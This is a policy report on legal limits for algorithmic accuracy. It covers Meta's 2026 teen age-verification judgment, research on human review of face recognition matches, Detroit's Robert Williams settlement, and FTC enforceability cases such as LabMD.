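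Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension, an early end, or plans for the system after the settlement. If the term ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep 81% of its larger housing ads within the 10% limit for race. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the government would have to prove discrimination in a new case instead of just showing that Meta missed a target. Outsiders could repeat the paired-ad test to see whether the housing label still changes who sees an ad.

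## How does Meta's 2026 judgment make age checks prove their accuracy?

A federal court in California entered a consent judgment with Meta on August 26, 2026, two months after the term of the company's housing-ad settlement was due to end. The judgment covers software that decides whether a Facebook or Instagram user is an adult. It sets numerical limits on how often an age check may mistake a minor for an adult, requires yearly tests, and gives an independent auditor access to raw data. The Rite Aid, IntelliVision and Workado orders set no maximum error rate, and the assessor of Meta's housing ads saw only totals.

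More than 50 attorneys general of states and territories joined the settlement with Meta. The states that sued had accused the company of designing its platforms to keep children and teenagers hooked and of misleading the public about the harm. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing, but it settled for up to $17.1 billion less than ten days into a trial, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Teenagers now face a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Neither rule works unless Meta can tell who is a teenager, and many teenagers have a reason to lie about their age.

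The parties negotiated the error limits privately. According to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), talks lasted more than two years and involved technical experts on all sides. The Daily Journal reports that the judge told the parties she had received the deal at 6 that morning and was inclined to grant it. She entered final judgment the same day. As with other consent decrees, her approval is not evidence that the limits are the right ones.

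### The limits

In this judgment, a false positive is a minor whom the software classifies as 18 or older. The limits on false positives depend on the user's age and on whether Meta bought the method from a supplier or developed it.

| | Ages 16–17 | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in methods, within one year | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own methods, within one year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own methods, within two years | 10% | 5% |

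The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), so the deadlines fall in August 2027 and August 2028. Summaries of the deal are often imprecise about the figures. For 13- to 15-year-olds, the clause reproduced in an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, lets Meta's own methods stay at 5% permanently, but the analysis itself says the limit is 3% for every method.

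The looser limits could tempt Meta to copy a supplier's product and present it as its own. The judgment guards against this by treating any Meta method that uses "the same or functionally identical technology and methodology" as a supplier's. The methods Meta already uses are different, according to Fortune (2026). Its software relies on patterns of activity, such as being offline during school hours, and on clues in posted photographs, such as height and bone structure. These are weaker evidence of age than a close-up of a face or an identity card, which may be why the states accepted more errors.

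Each limit applies to an average across two or three years of age, so a method can pass while doing badly on the oldest teenagers in the band. For example, a method that wrongly cleared 5% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds would average 10% in a test with equal numbers of each.

New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act use narrower age bands than the judgment. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, gives the limits as 15% at age 17, 8% at 16, 2% at 14 and 15, and 1% from 8 to 13. With equal numbers at each age, a method that just met these limits would average 11.5% for 16- and 17-year-olds and about 1.7% for 13- to 15-year-olds. New York is therefore slightly more lenient than the judgment with the older group and much stricter with the younger one.

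### What a strict limit costs adults

The judgment limits how often software classes a minor as an adult (a false positive) but not how often it classes an adult as a minor. Software that called every user a minor would therefore pass with a false positive rate of zero. Virginia's 98% rule for police face recognition had the reverse flaw, because it set no limit on false positives.

The size of the problem depends on how precisely the software can estimate age. Suppose a method estimates age from faces, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. Meta then chooses a cutoff, the estimated age at which it will accept someone as an adult. A higher cutoff keeps out more minors but also rejects more adults. The three-year figure is invented, but any imprecise method involves this trade-off.

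| Real age | Error | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 20.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Classed as an adult | 16% | 2% |
| 17 | Classed as an adult | 37% | 10% |
| 19 | Classed as a minor | 37% | 74% |
| 21 | Classed as a minor | 16% | 49% |
| 25 | Classed as a minor | 1% | 9% |

With a cut-off of 18, the software classifies far too many minors as adults. Raising the cut-off by about three years brings both groups within the limits for third-party methods, but the software then treats three-quarters of 19-year-olds and nearly half of 21-year-olds as minors. Meta could avoid this only by using a more precise method or offering a second check, such as an identity document.

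Even so, leaving out a limit on how often adults are mistaken for teenagers is less reckless here than leaving out a false positive limit was in Virginia. A police force suffers little when its software picks out the wrong person. Meta earns money from the time adults spend on its platforms, so it has a commercial reason to avoid mistakenly locking them out after two hours. It has a much weaker reason to catch teenagers posing as adults, which is the error the states chose to limit.

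Meta's interests don't fully protect adults, though, because an adult whom the software misclassifies as a minor may give up an identity document to regain an ordinary account, and Meta loses nothing. The judgment gives people who say they are adults a right to appeal, with a "timely" decision and an explanation, but sets no specific deadline. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* criticizes the age provisions for not addressing the balance between accuracy and adults' access to features.

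### How the tests must work

Meta must have every age-check method tested each year. The tests can't use the data that trained the method, whereas the Workado order only made the company keep records of how it avoided testing on training data. The tests must also reflect realistic conditions, as the Rite Aid order would have required, and report results for different demographic groups.

The duty to report results by group matters because the limits vary only by age. Suppose a tenth of the 13- to 15-year-olds in a test belong to a group with a false positive rate of 12%, while the rate for everyone else is 2%. The overall rate is 3%, so a purchased method would pass even though its false positive rate is six times as high for that group. The group results would at least show the auditor the gap.

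An accredited outside tester examines the methods Meta buys from other companies. Meta tests its own methods, and the outside tester checks its work. This arrangement has a practical case because a laboratory can test a face-based method by recruiting teenagers, checking their birth certificates and photographing them, but it can't easily test software that relies on months of someone's Instagram activity, since only Meta has those records.

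But Meta also has to find accounts whose owners' real ages it knows. The easiest to find are those of teenagers who gave their true birthdate or whose parents supervise their accounts, and these teenagers are probably the least likely to behave like adults online. Testing the software on them could make it look better than it is at spotting teenagers who lied. An outsider who only rechecked Meta's arithmetic would miss this problem, so an outside check is much more useful if it also covers how Meta chose the accounts.

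The judgment also grants Meta a presumption of compliance, on certain conditions. A legal presumption normally shifts the burden of proof, so a state that doubted a favorable result would need its own evidence, such as a flaw in the sample. The Rite Aid order instead left the company to show that its system worked. Meta's presumption therefore makes the quality of the tests more important, including the number of teenagers in them.

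### How many teenagers a test needs

A test measures the error rate in a sample, which can differ from the true rate by luck. To show that the true rate is below a limit, the tester needs enough people to rule out a lucky result. For a limit *L* and a measured rate *p*, a standard approximation for 95% confidence is:

*n* = 1.645² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*L* − *p*)²

Suppose a purchased method has an actual false positive rate of 2% for 13- to 15-year-olds, and the test measures it exactly. With a limit of 3%, the test needs a sample size *n* of 2.706 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.0001, or about 530 teenagers. The required sample grows quickly as the rate approaches the limit.

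| Limit | Measured rate | Teenagers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | about 530 |
| 3% | 2.5% | about 2,640 |
| 5% | 4% | about 1,040 |
| 10% | 8% | about 500 |
| 10% | 9% | about 2,220 |

Even 530 is too low, because the approximation is rough when errors are rare. An exact calculation gives about 850. A method with a true error rate of 2% will also measure above 2% in roughly half of all tests, just by chance. A tester would need well over 1,000 teenagers to have an 80% chance of proving that such a method was good enough.

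The tester needs the same number of teenagers for each group it wants to draw conclusions about. Dividing six ethnic groups by sex makes 12 subgroups, which would require about 6,400 teenagers aged 13 to 15 on the optimistic figure. The National Physical Laboratory's test of police software had 401 volunteers, which was too few for some comparisons of this kind.

The clause that sets the error limits specifies no confidence level or minimum sample size, so a company could compare the measured rate directly with the limit, however small the test. Suppose a method bought from another company has a true error rate of 5%, well above the 3% limit. In a test of 100 teenagers, it would have about a 26% chance of making three errors or fewer and appearing to pass. If the company could run four such tests and submit the best, the chance would be about 70%. In a single test of 1,000 teenagers, the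 chance of appearing to pass would be well under 1%.

The auditor could fix this because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the auditor will establish or approve the methods and metrics for judging Meta's compliance. Requiring 95% confidence for every subgroup would make the same limits much harder to meet than accepting a simple average.

### Teenagers who try to look older

The limits apply to false positive rates "excluding method circumvention," so if a 15-year-old tricks the software into classing her as an adult, the error doesn't count toward them. Gioino (2026) notes in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that children have drawn facial hair on themselves to fool age-estimation software.

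Tricks are excluded because their success depends on which ones teenagers know that month, whereas a laboratory can measure how software handles ordinary faces in a way that others can repeat. As a result, the measured error rate may be well below the share of teenagers who actually get adult accounts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers aged 17 try a trick that works half the time, and the software wrongly clears 9% of the other 900. Then 131 of the 1,000, or 13.1%, get through, but the rate that counts is 9%, which is within the limit.

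Repeated attempts could widen the gap. If a minor has a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance to 27%. In practice, the increase would be smaller because the software would probably give similar results for the same face each time. A similar problem arises if Meta lets a user who fails one method try another, because the limits apply to each method separately. Two methods that each wrongly clear 10% of 17-year-olds could together clear up to 19% if their errors were unrelated, and more if the second tended to clear those the first had caught.

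The judgment deals with circumvention in other ways. Meta must discourage it, for example by limiting attempts, and must monitor accounts that have passed as adult for signs that their owners are minors. If Meta then suspects that a user is a minor, the user can take another check or accept a teenager's account. Meta must also treat new users as teenagers, whatever age they gave, if it has not checked their age two weeks after they open an account, so a teenager can't keep an adult's privileges by ignoring the check. A separate provision, however, covers the protections for new users who said they were adults.

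None of these duties has a numerical standard like the error limits. New York's rules do set one, requiring platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy, according to Zweifel-Keegan. They also count an inconclusive check as a false positive. The 98% standard is hard to verify because a platform can't easily count the tricks it missed. A tester could pay teenagers to try to beat the check and record how many succeed. That would measure the error the states care about most, but the result would go out of date as teenagers found new tricks.

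### An auditor with access to raw data

The states and Meta jointly choose the auditor, and Meta pays. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents, and information from the age checks, and can question Meta's staff, subject to legal privilege. Guidehouse had much less access when it checked the housing ads. An auditor who can see individual test results could notice whether Meta had counted failed attempts as circumvention, dropped difficult accounts from a sample, or run several tests and reported only one.

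The auditor can also approve Meta's plans for correcting a failure. Under the Rite Aid order, the company would have decided for itself whether its repairs were adequate, but Meta has to convince an auditor the states helped choose. The auditor can also take concerns to the attorneys general. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is honoring the terms.

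The auditor serves for about five of the agreement's ten years. If the five years run from the date the judgment took effect, they end in August 2031, three years after the final limits for Meta's own methods begin. Meta must keep testing after that, but the states will have nobody inside the company to examine how it tests. Less may depend on the age checks by then, because the Knight-Georgetown Institute says the mandatory limits on teenagers' use also last only five years, unless Snap, TikTok and Google agree to stricter ones.

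The public will see only summaries of the auditor's work, with confidential material removed. Outside researchers could learn from a summary whether Meta passed, but perhaps not how many teenagers were tested or which groups had the most errors. Guidehouse's published reports gave enough detail for researchers to work out what the housing-ad targets had missed. A published table of sample sizes, errors and exclusions for each method would allow similar scrutiny without identifying any teenager.

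### The case for the deal and the objections to it

The states say they won enforceable protections. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General emphasized the auditor's "expansive access" and promised changes within months. A commentator on PBS called the section on age checks "reasonably good because it has measurement."

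The states also obtained terms that legislatures have struggled to impose. Zweifel-Keegan points out that courts have blocked several state laws on free-speech grounds, including a Virginia law that would have limited minors to one hour a day on some apps. Meta can't easily raise the same objection to limits it agreed to.

EFF objects to the checks even if they are accurate. Adults will have to prove their age to keep an ordinary account, which EFF says threatens their anonymity and privacy without directly benefiting them. It also argues that the judgment makes Meta collect and analyze more information about its users, when the states should have pushed for less. Meta must look for signs of false ages, link people's secondary accounts and supply the auditor with data. The deal does not stop the attorneys general from seeking the same data for other investigations.

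The judgment requires Meta to queue age-check data for deletion once it has determined a user's age. EFF notes that Meta then has a "reasonable period of time" to delete it, which the judgment doesn't define, and may keep some data about how the checks worked. But stricter deletion would make accuracy harder to verify. If Meta has deleted a user's selfie, the auditor can't run it through the software again to check the original decision. Testing on paid volunteers who have agreed to let the tester keep their pictures would avoid most of this conflict for face-based methods. It would not help much with software that estimates age from people's activity, which needs real accounts.

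EFF's objection that there is no limit on how many adults can be misclassified as minors is easier to address. The annual tests could include adults as well as teenagers and report how many adults, particularly those aged 18 to 25, the software classes as minors. The states could then judge whether Meta was meeting its existing limits by shutting out young adults, even without a separate limit for adults.

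New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, stayed out of the deal after winning his own jury verdict and court order against Meta. He told Gioino he had hoped for a ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors and for stronger safeguards in private messages, both of which New Mexico had won in court. His complaints don't concern the testing, and he called the settlement "real progress."

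New Mexico got less on verification. Its court ordered Meta to improve its age-checking tools and to ask for proof of age from users it knows or estimates to be under 13, but it is unclear what would count as proof, according to PBS. Swift reports that New Mexico also could not get an independent auditor.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) examines both the larger multistate settlement and Texas's separate agreement with Meta. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have reported the auditor's appointment. The auditor will have until August 2027, when the first limits take effect, to decide how many teenagers a test must include and what counts as circumvention.

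## Can monitoring and human review catch the errors that testing misses?

Meta has to keep monitoring accounts that have passed an age check, because teenagers will find tricks that no laboratory tried. Every test covers only the conditions the tester thought of. Monitoring and human review are supposed to catch the remaining errors. Monitoring measures how often a system is wrong in real use, and human review lets a person stop a wrong output before anyone acts on it.

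Monitoring and human review can both catch these errors, but monitoring requires a way to learn which outputs were wrong, and stores and police forces often don't have one. Human review is limited because people are surprisingly bad at comparing strangers' faces. The main legal example, a 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, therefore relies heavily on evidence from outside the face search.

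### Learning whether an alert was right

Unlike a tester, who already knows who is in the pictures, a store does not know who has just walked in. If an employee asks a flagged customer to leave, the customer may protest or simply go, and neither reaction shows whether the software was right. Police learn more, because an investigation may turn up DNA or an alibi. But if an innocent person pleads guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, the police will record the match as correct.

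Missing records make the problem worse. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told employees to report bad matches but did not make sure they did. Suppose a store has 1,000 alerts, and employees record an outcome for 340 of them, including 100 bad matches. If every unrecorded alert was right, 10% of all the alerts were wrong. If every unrecorded alert was wrong, the figure is 76%. The store could narrow that range by investigating a random sample of the unrecorded alerts. Investigating only alerts that led to complaints would not help much, because people who complain are not typical.

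Alerts also provide no information about the people the software missed. A store could measure those errors by adding volunteers to its watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

### How well people compare faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a screen showed the student standing at their desk. The 30 officers accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones. Real impostors would probably have been harder to catch, because the researchers chose each false photo from only 17 people of the same sex.

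Passport officers with long service did no better than newer ones. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79%, against 81% for the general public. One likely reason is that they rarely find out whether their decisions were right, so they can't learn from their mistakes. For the same reason, it is hard to train reviewers in any workplace that cannot monitor its errors.

Choosing from a list is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), people compared a passport photo with the eight most similar faces that software had found among more than a million others. The right person was on half of the lists. Students gave the correct answer for only 45% of the adults, and passport staff who used the software at work did no better than untrained people. In NIST's tests, the same software had put the right picture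 in its top eight about 90% of the time, so most of the errors in such a system would come from its users.

The same study also contains the best evidence for human review. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their working day comparing faces, scored 20 percentage points higher than the other groups. The sample is small, and the passport office may have picked people who were already good at the task. Whether training or selection explains the higher scores, the finding would help an employer, which can train reviewers or select them by testing their ability.

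Untrained people can also catch many errors. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 volunteers pairs of strangers whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar, without telling them what the algorithm had decided. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at a loose threshold and 21% of those that would also occur at a much stricter one. Two strangers must look very alike to produce a false match at a strict threshold, so these errors are harder for people to spot too.

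A loose threshold is still no safer, because reviewers would accept more false matches in total. In 10 million comparisons between strangers, about 9,000 would score between the thresholds that allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000. Reviewers would accept about 765 of these as matches. Only about 90 would score between the thresholds for one in 100,000 and one in a million, and reviewers would accept about 19 of them.

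Review also introduces errors, because the volunteers failed to recognize a third of the genuine matches. The share of hard false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms, although the algorithms had similar error rates. Buyers can't tell from a NIST ranking which product's mistakes their staff are likely to catch.

### How the software's answer sways the reviewer

A reviewer in a store or police station usually knows what the software has concluded. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how such knowledge affects people's judgments. They tested 376 volunteers and analyzed results from 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no prior answer, while others saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair "same" or "different." The researchers assigned the labels regardless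 of whether the faces matched.

Volunteers accepted 25% of the false matches when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different." The label didn't change how well they could tell faces apart, but it did change how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. The effect was the same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person.

The same rates can be applied to the invented chain of shops whose software produces 436 alerts a day, of which 400 are false.

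| | False alerts acted on | Correct alerts acted on | Share of those alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 400 | 36 | 8% |
| Reviewer sees "same person" | 100 | 26 | 21% |
| Reviewer sees no answer | 76 | 25 | 25% |

Human review would spare about 300 innocent customers a day, but about four out of five customers whom staff then approached would still be innocent. Hiding the software's answer seems to help a little, though the study's clearest result was the difference between the two labels.

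People also don't always follow the software. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues had 110 Londoners judge 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with an algorithm's help. The algorithm was right about every pair, and the researchers had told participants it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Its help improved their accuracy, but nobody got every pair right, because people kept overruling correct answers.

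One group saw the algorithm's similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch." The second group was more inclined to answer "match" and was overconfident about the pairs the algorithm was least certain about. Rite Aid's alerts also generally left out the score.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatched pairs when only 10% were. As software improves, its reviewers see fewer mistakes and may get worse at noticing them.

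### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a 2018 theft from a Shinola watch store. Face recognition software had flagged his driver's license photo as a possible match for a man on the store's security video (Insurance Journal, 2024). He spent 30 hours in custody, according to Metro Times.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Michigan State Police searched 49 million photographs and got a list of 243 candidates. The software ranked eight pictures above the one of Williams, but a human examiner chose his. The examiner therefore selected the wrong man rather than just missing an error by the software.

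Detroit police then put Williams in a photo line-up and obtained a warrant. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU, which represented him, also says the city had no policy on face recognition at the time.

The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid Williams $300,000, according to Fortune (2024). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) ended the lawsuit but let the court enforce the settlement for four years. If the police break its terms, Williams can go back to the judge, an option the FTC's order did not give the shoppers Rite Aid misidentified. The judge can order the police to comply and may award legal costs, but the settlement sets no fine.

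### What Detroit police must do before an arrest

The settlement does not require anyone to test the software. It sets conditions for each step between a search and an arrest.

| Step | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Search | A still image, in a case of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
| Investigative lead | Agreement from two examiners and a supervisor |
| Photo line-up | Independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and a witness who saw the culprit in person |
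| Arrest or warrant request | Independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanding officers |

Examiners must also record anything that makes a match less reliable, such as poor lighting or edits to the picture, and state how many other photographs of the suspect the database holds. This number can help the defense. If the software picked out only one of a man's six photographs, its failure to pick out the other five is evidence against the match.

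The restriction on line-ups makes sense because a witness may not provide an independent second opinion. Face recognition searches for someone who looks like the culprit, so an innocent person it finds is the kind of person a witness might pick by mistake. Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students, who studied photographs of a man until they could recognize him and then viewed line-ups of six pictures. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the man with the closest look-alike that software found in a gallery of other people.

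| Pictures searched for a look-alike | Students who picked the look-alike | Students who correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 38% |

When the real man was present, 55% of students picked him. Based on these figures, if a face match has a 50% chance of being right, a witness picking the suspect from a line-up raises that chance to about 87% with the smallest gallery but only 73% with the largest. If the match starts with a 10% chance, a pick with the largest gallery raises it to just 23%.

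The experiment used only eight men as suspects, and the students, unlike most witnesses, had studied several clear photographs. But the database in the Williams case was about 2,000 times as large as the experiment's largest gallery, so a real search might find an even closer look-alike.

The settlement also bars police from putting a picture that came from a face search into a line-up. That rule would achieve little on its own. In another Detroit case, a search returned an old booking photo of Porcha Woodruff. Police used a different picture of her in the line-up, and the victim chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Requiring other evidence before the line-up addresses the risk that the person found by the search only looks like the culprit. Indiana adopted a similar requirement in a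 state law that took effect in 2026.

### What has happened in Detroit since

Detroit police now rarely use the software. They ran 28 searches in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit, and nine in 2025, which Biometric Update says was 91% fewer than in 2023. The nine searches produced one lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that broke the policy that year, though the department did the counting itself.

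Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules were having their intended effect, but that the number of searches should be zero. The fall in searches has probably done more to prevent wrongful arrests than any improvement in how officers review matches. Nobody has reported how many crimes went unsolved because of the drop in searches.

The department also had 180 days to audit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face recognition lead. For each case, its civil rights division had to determine whether independent evidence supported the arrest, and tell prosecutors if none did. The audit section does not require the department to publish the results or inform the people it arrested. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete, but the findings do not appear to be public.

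Monitoring remains the weakest part of the arrangement. The police must report each week how many searches they made, for which crimes, and how many produced leads, but not whether the leads were right. BridgeDetroit reports that the police have no data on arrests or convictions that followed a match. The department had one lead in a year, so it could easily record how each lead turned out.

Even establishing that police used the software can be hard. LaDonna Crutchfield sued over her January 2024 arrest, which came five months before the settlement, and blamed face recognition. Police say the technology had nothing to do with the case, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*. The settlement requires police to give prosecutors the face recognition records when someone is charged, but someone arrested and released without charge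 may never see them.

### When the safeguard is only a warning

Many police forces tell officers that a face recognition match is only a lead. Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when one of its detectives arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Vizcay Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If the allegations are true, the detective arrested him based on the match alone, which the policy was meant to prevent.

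CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police in most of the known cases had been warned not to treat a match as an identification. These cases show that a warning alone is easy to ignore, but not how often warnings work, because arrests that officers decide against don't make the news. In Detroit, an officer also needs other evidence and two signatures.

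### What makes a review worth having

A second reviewer adds little if they already know what the first one decided. Detroit's second examiner has to "corroborate" a lead, which suggests they see the first examiner's choice. Howard and colleagues found that people are as easily swayed by another person's answer as by a computer's. The department could instead give the second examiner the same list of candidates without revealing the choice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* similarly suggests having people decide before they see the software's answer. It also suggests sending reviewers only the cases in which the software is uncertain. That would save time, but nobody would check the software's most confident mistakes.

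Reviewers also need enough time. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite experiments in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces when they were rushed or had worked through a long session. A later study, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, states a related finding in its title. But more time does not guarantee better decisions. The Sydney passport officers took much longer than students to compare photographs and were slightly more accurate in only one of four conditions.

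A reviewer must be able to stop the action that would follow a match. A Rite Aid employee who doubted a match usually had to go against the instruction in the alert. In Detroit, either commanding officer can refuse an arrest by ticking a box marked "denied," but neither can substitute their own opinion of a face for missing evidence. This limits the harm from a bad reviewer, who can block a good lead but can't create grounds for an arrest.

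Those boxes could also show whether commanders are really reviewing, but the weekly reports omit how often they tick "denied." Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a commander who never refuses may be getting excellent leads or signing without reading.

An employer can check whether reviewers are simply approving the software's matches by secretly mixing in cases to which it knows the answer. It could give a reviewer 50 false matches and 50 genuine ones, so that rejecting every pair would not earn a perfect score. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers caught about 80% of the hardest false matches, so a reviewer who catches only 10 of the 50 is probably approving whatever the software produces. Telling reviewers their results would also give them the feedback that the passport officers lacked, although White and colleagues say such training has so far produced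 only modest gains.

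## What makes a testing order enforceable?

Detroit's settlement requires two commanding officers to approve an arrest in writing, so a judge could tell from the paperwork whether they did. Many testing duties are much harder to check. Rite Aid had to have evidence that its system's results were "likely to be accurate," but two experts could disagree about whether a test report showed that. Even a clear order achieves little if the outside assessor relies on what the company says or the regulator stops caring about the problem. The FTC's record includes examples of both.

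### The laboratory that refused to settle

LabMD, a small company that tested medical samples for cancer, fought the FTC over data security and won. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to get a copy.

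In its complaint, the FTC went well beyond LimeWire and alleged that general weaknesses in LabMD's security, such as poor training and outdated software, were unfair when taken together. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that consumers were harmed or likely to be. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security program for at least 20 years. The company had already stopped operating, but it appealed.

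The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair and objected only to the remedy. Judge Gerald Tjoflat illustrated the problem with a hypothetical attempt to enforce the order. In his example, the FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks a particular safeguard. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need it, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. The judge would have to rule against the FTC, because contempt requires "clear and convincing" proof and nothing in the order shows which expert is right.

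If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, he would be adding *x* to the order after the fact. The agency could then return for *y* and later *z*, until the court was helping it manage the company. The same standard applies when the FTC seeks civil penalties. At the time, these penalties could reach $41,484 for each day of a continuing violation. Tjoflat wrote that fining a company under an imprecise order may deny it due process.

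The court suggested that a complaint about LimeWire alone might have led to an enforceable order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. A judge could easily tell whether the company had obeyed. But that order would not have addressed another weakness the FTC alleged, that employees emailed patient data to their personal accounts.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. LabMD had also never agreed to its order, whereas a company that signs a consent order can hardly claim that its wording was a surprise. Still, the decision cast doubt on the enforceability of most of the FTC's existing data security settlements, which had similar wording, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018).

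The government had already lost a real dispute of this kind over a consent decree. In 2007, the drug company Bayer agreed to make health claims for its supplements only if it had "competent and reliable scientific evidence," the phrase that later appeared in the Rite Aid order. The government sought to hold Bayer in contempt over its advertising for a probiotic. The government's expert testified that such claims needed randomized trials, but Bayer's experts disagreed. In 2015, a federal judge in New Jersey ruled for Bayer because the decree did not mention randomized trials.

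By the same reasoning, the FTC could have proved that Rite Aid kept a photograph that had produced two recorded errors, but would have struggled to prove that an annual test was too small or too easy.

### How the FTC rewrote its orders

In January 2020, Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described how the agency had strengthened its data security orders. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) examined seven of the recent orders and traced part of the change to the LabMD decision. Companies subject to the orders included the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link, according to Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection*.

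The new orders still required a general security program, but added specific safeguards that matched the failures in each complaint, such as encryption, yearly staff training, and limits on who could open sensitive files. Senior officers had to certify compliance every year, and the board had to receive the written program.

According to the law firm Fenwick, the FTC also began requiring assessors to look for gaps and weaknesses in a company's safeguards, in addition to certifying that they were effective, and its orders prohibited companies from misleading the assessors. Assessors had to keep their working papers and could not use certain legal privileges to withhold them from the FTC. Every two years, the agency could refuse to approve an assessor and make the company hire another.

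Critics thought the changes fell short. Ben Sperry, a longtime critic of the FTC's approach to data security, wrote in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) that the changes dealt with only a small part of the problem. Four lawyers also criticized the new orders in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020).

The critics have a point, because the general duty remains and two experts can still disagree about it. But the FTC no longer has to rely on it alone. If Equifax fails to encrypt a file that its order requires it to encrypt, the agency doesn't need an expert on what is reasonable. A testing duty could also combine general and specific terms, by naming the kind of error to measure, the minimum sample size, the source of the pictures and the level of statistical confidence. The Rite Aid order came four years after this rewrite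 but did not specify its testing duty in that much detail.

### Precise duties and broad ones

A company can obey a precise duty without making anyone safer, while a broad duty covers more of the ways people get hurt but lets the company dispute what it requires. The duties below are simplified from the LabMD and Rite Aid orders and Virginia's law, except for the one in the last row, which is invented.

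| Duty | What the regulator must prove | How a company could comply and still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "reasonable" safeguards | That a reasonable program would include something the company lacks | Hire an expert who calls its program reasonable |
| Test the system every year | That the company did not test it | Run an easy test |
| Remove a photo after two recorded errors | That the log shows two errors and the photo is still in use | Record few errors |
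| Find at least 98% of the people in a gallery | That the score was lower | Lower the threshold and accept more false matches |
| Wrongly flag no more than 1 visitor in 1,000 | That a sample of visits shows a higher rate | Treat the people it does flag more harshly |

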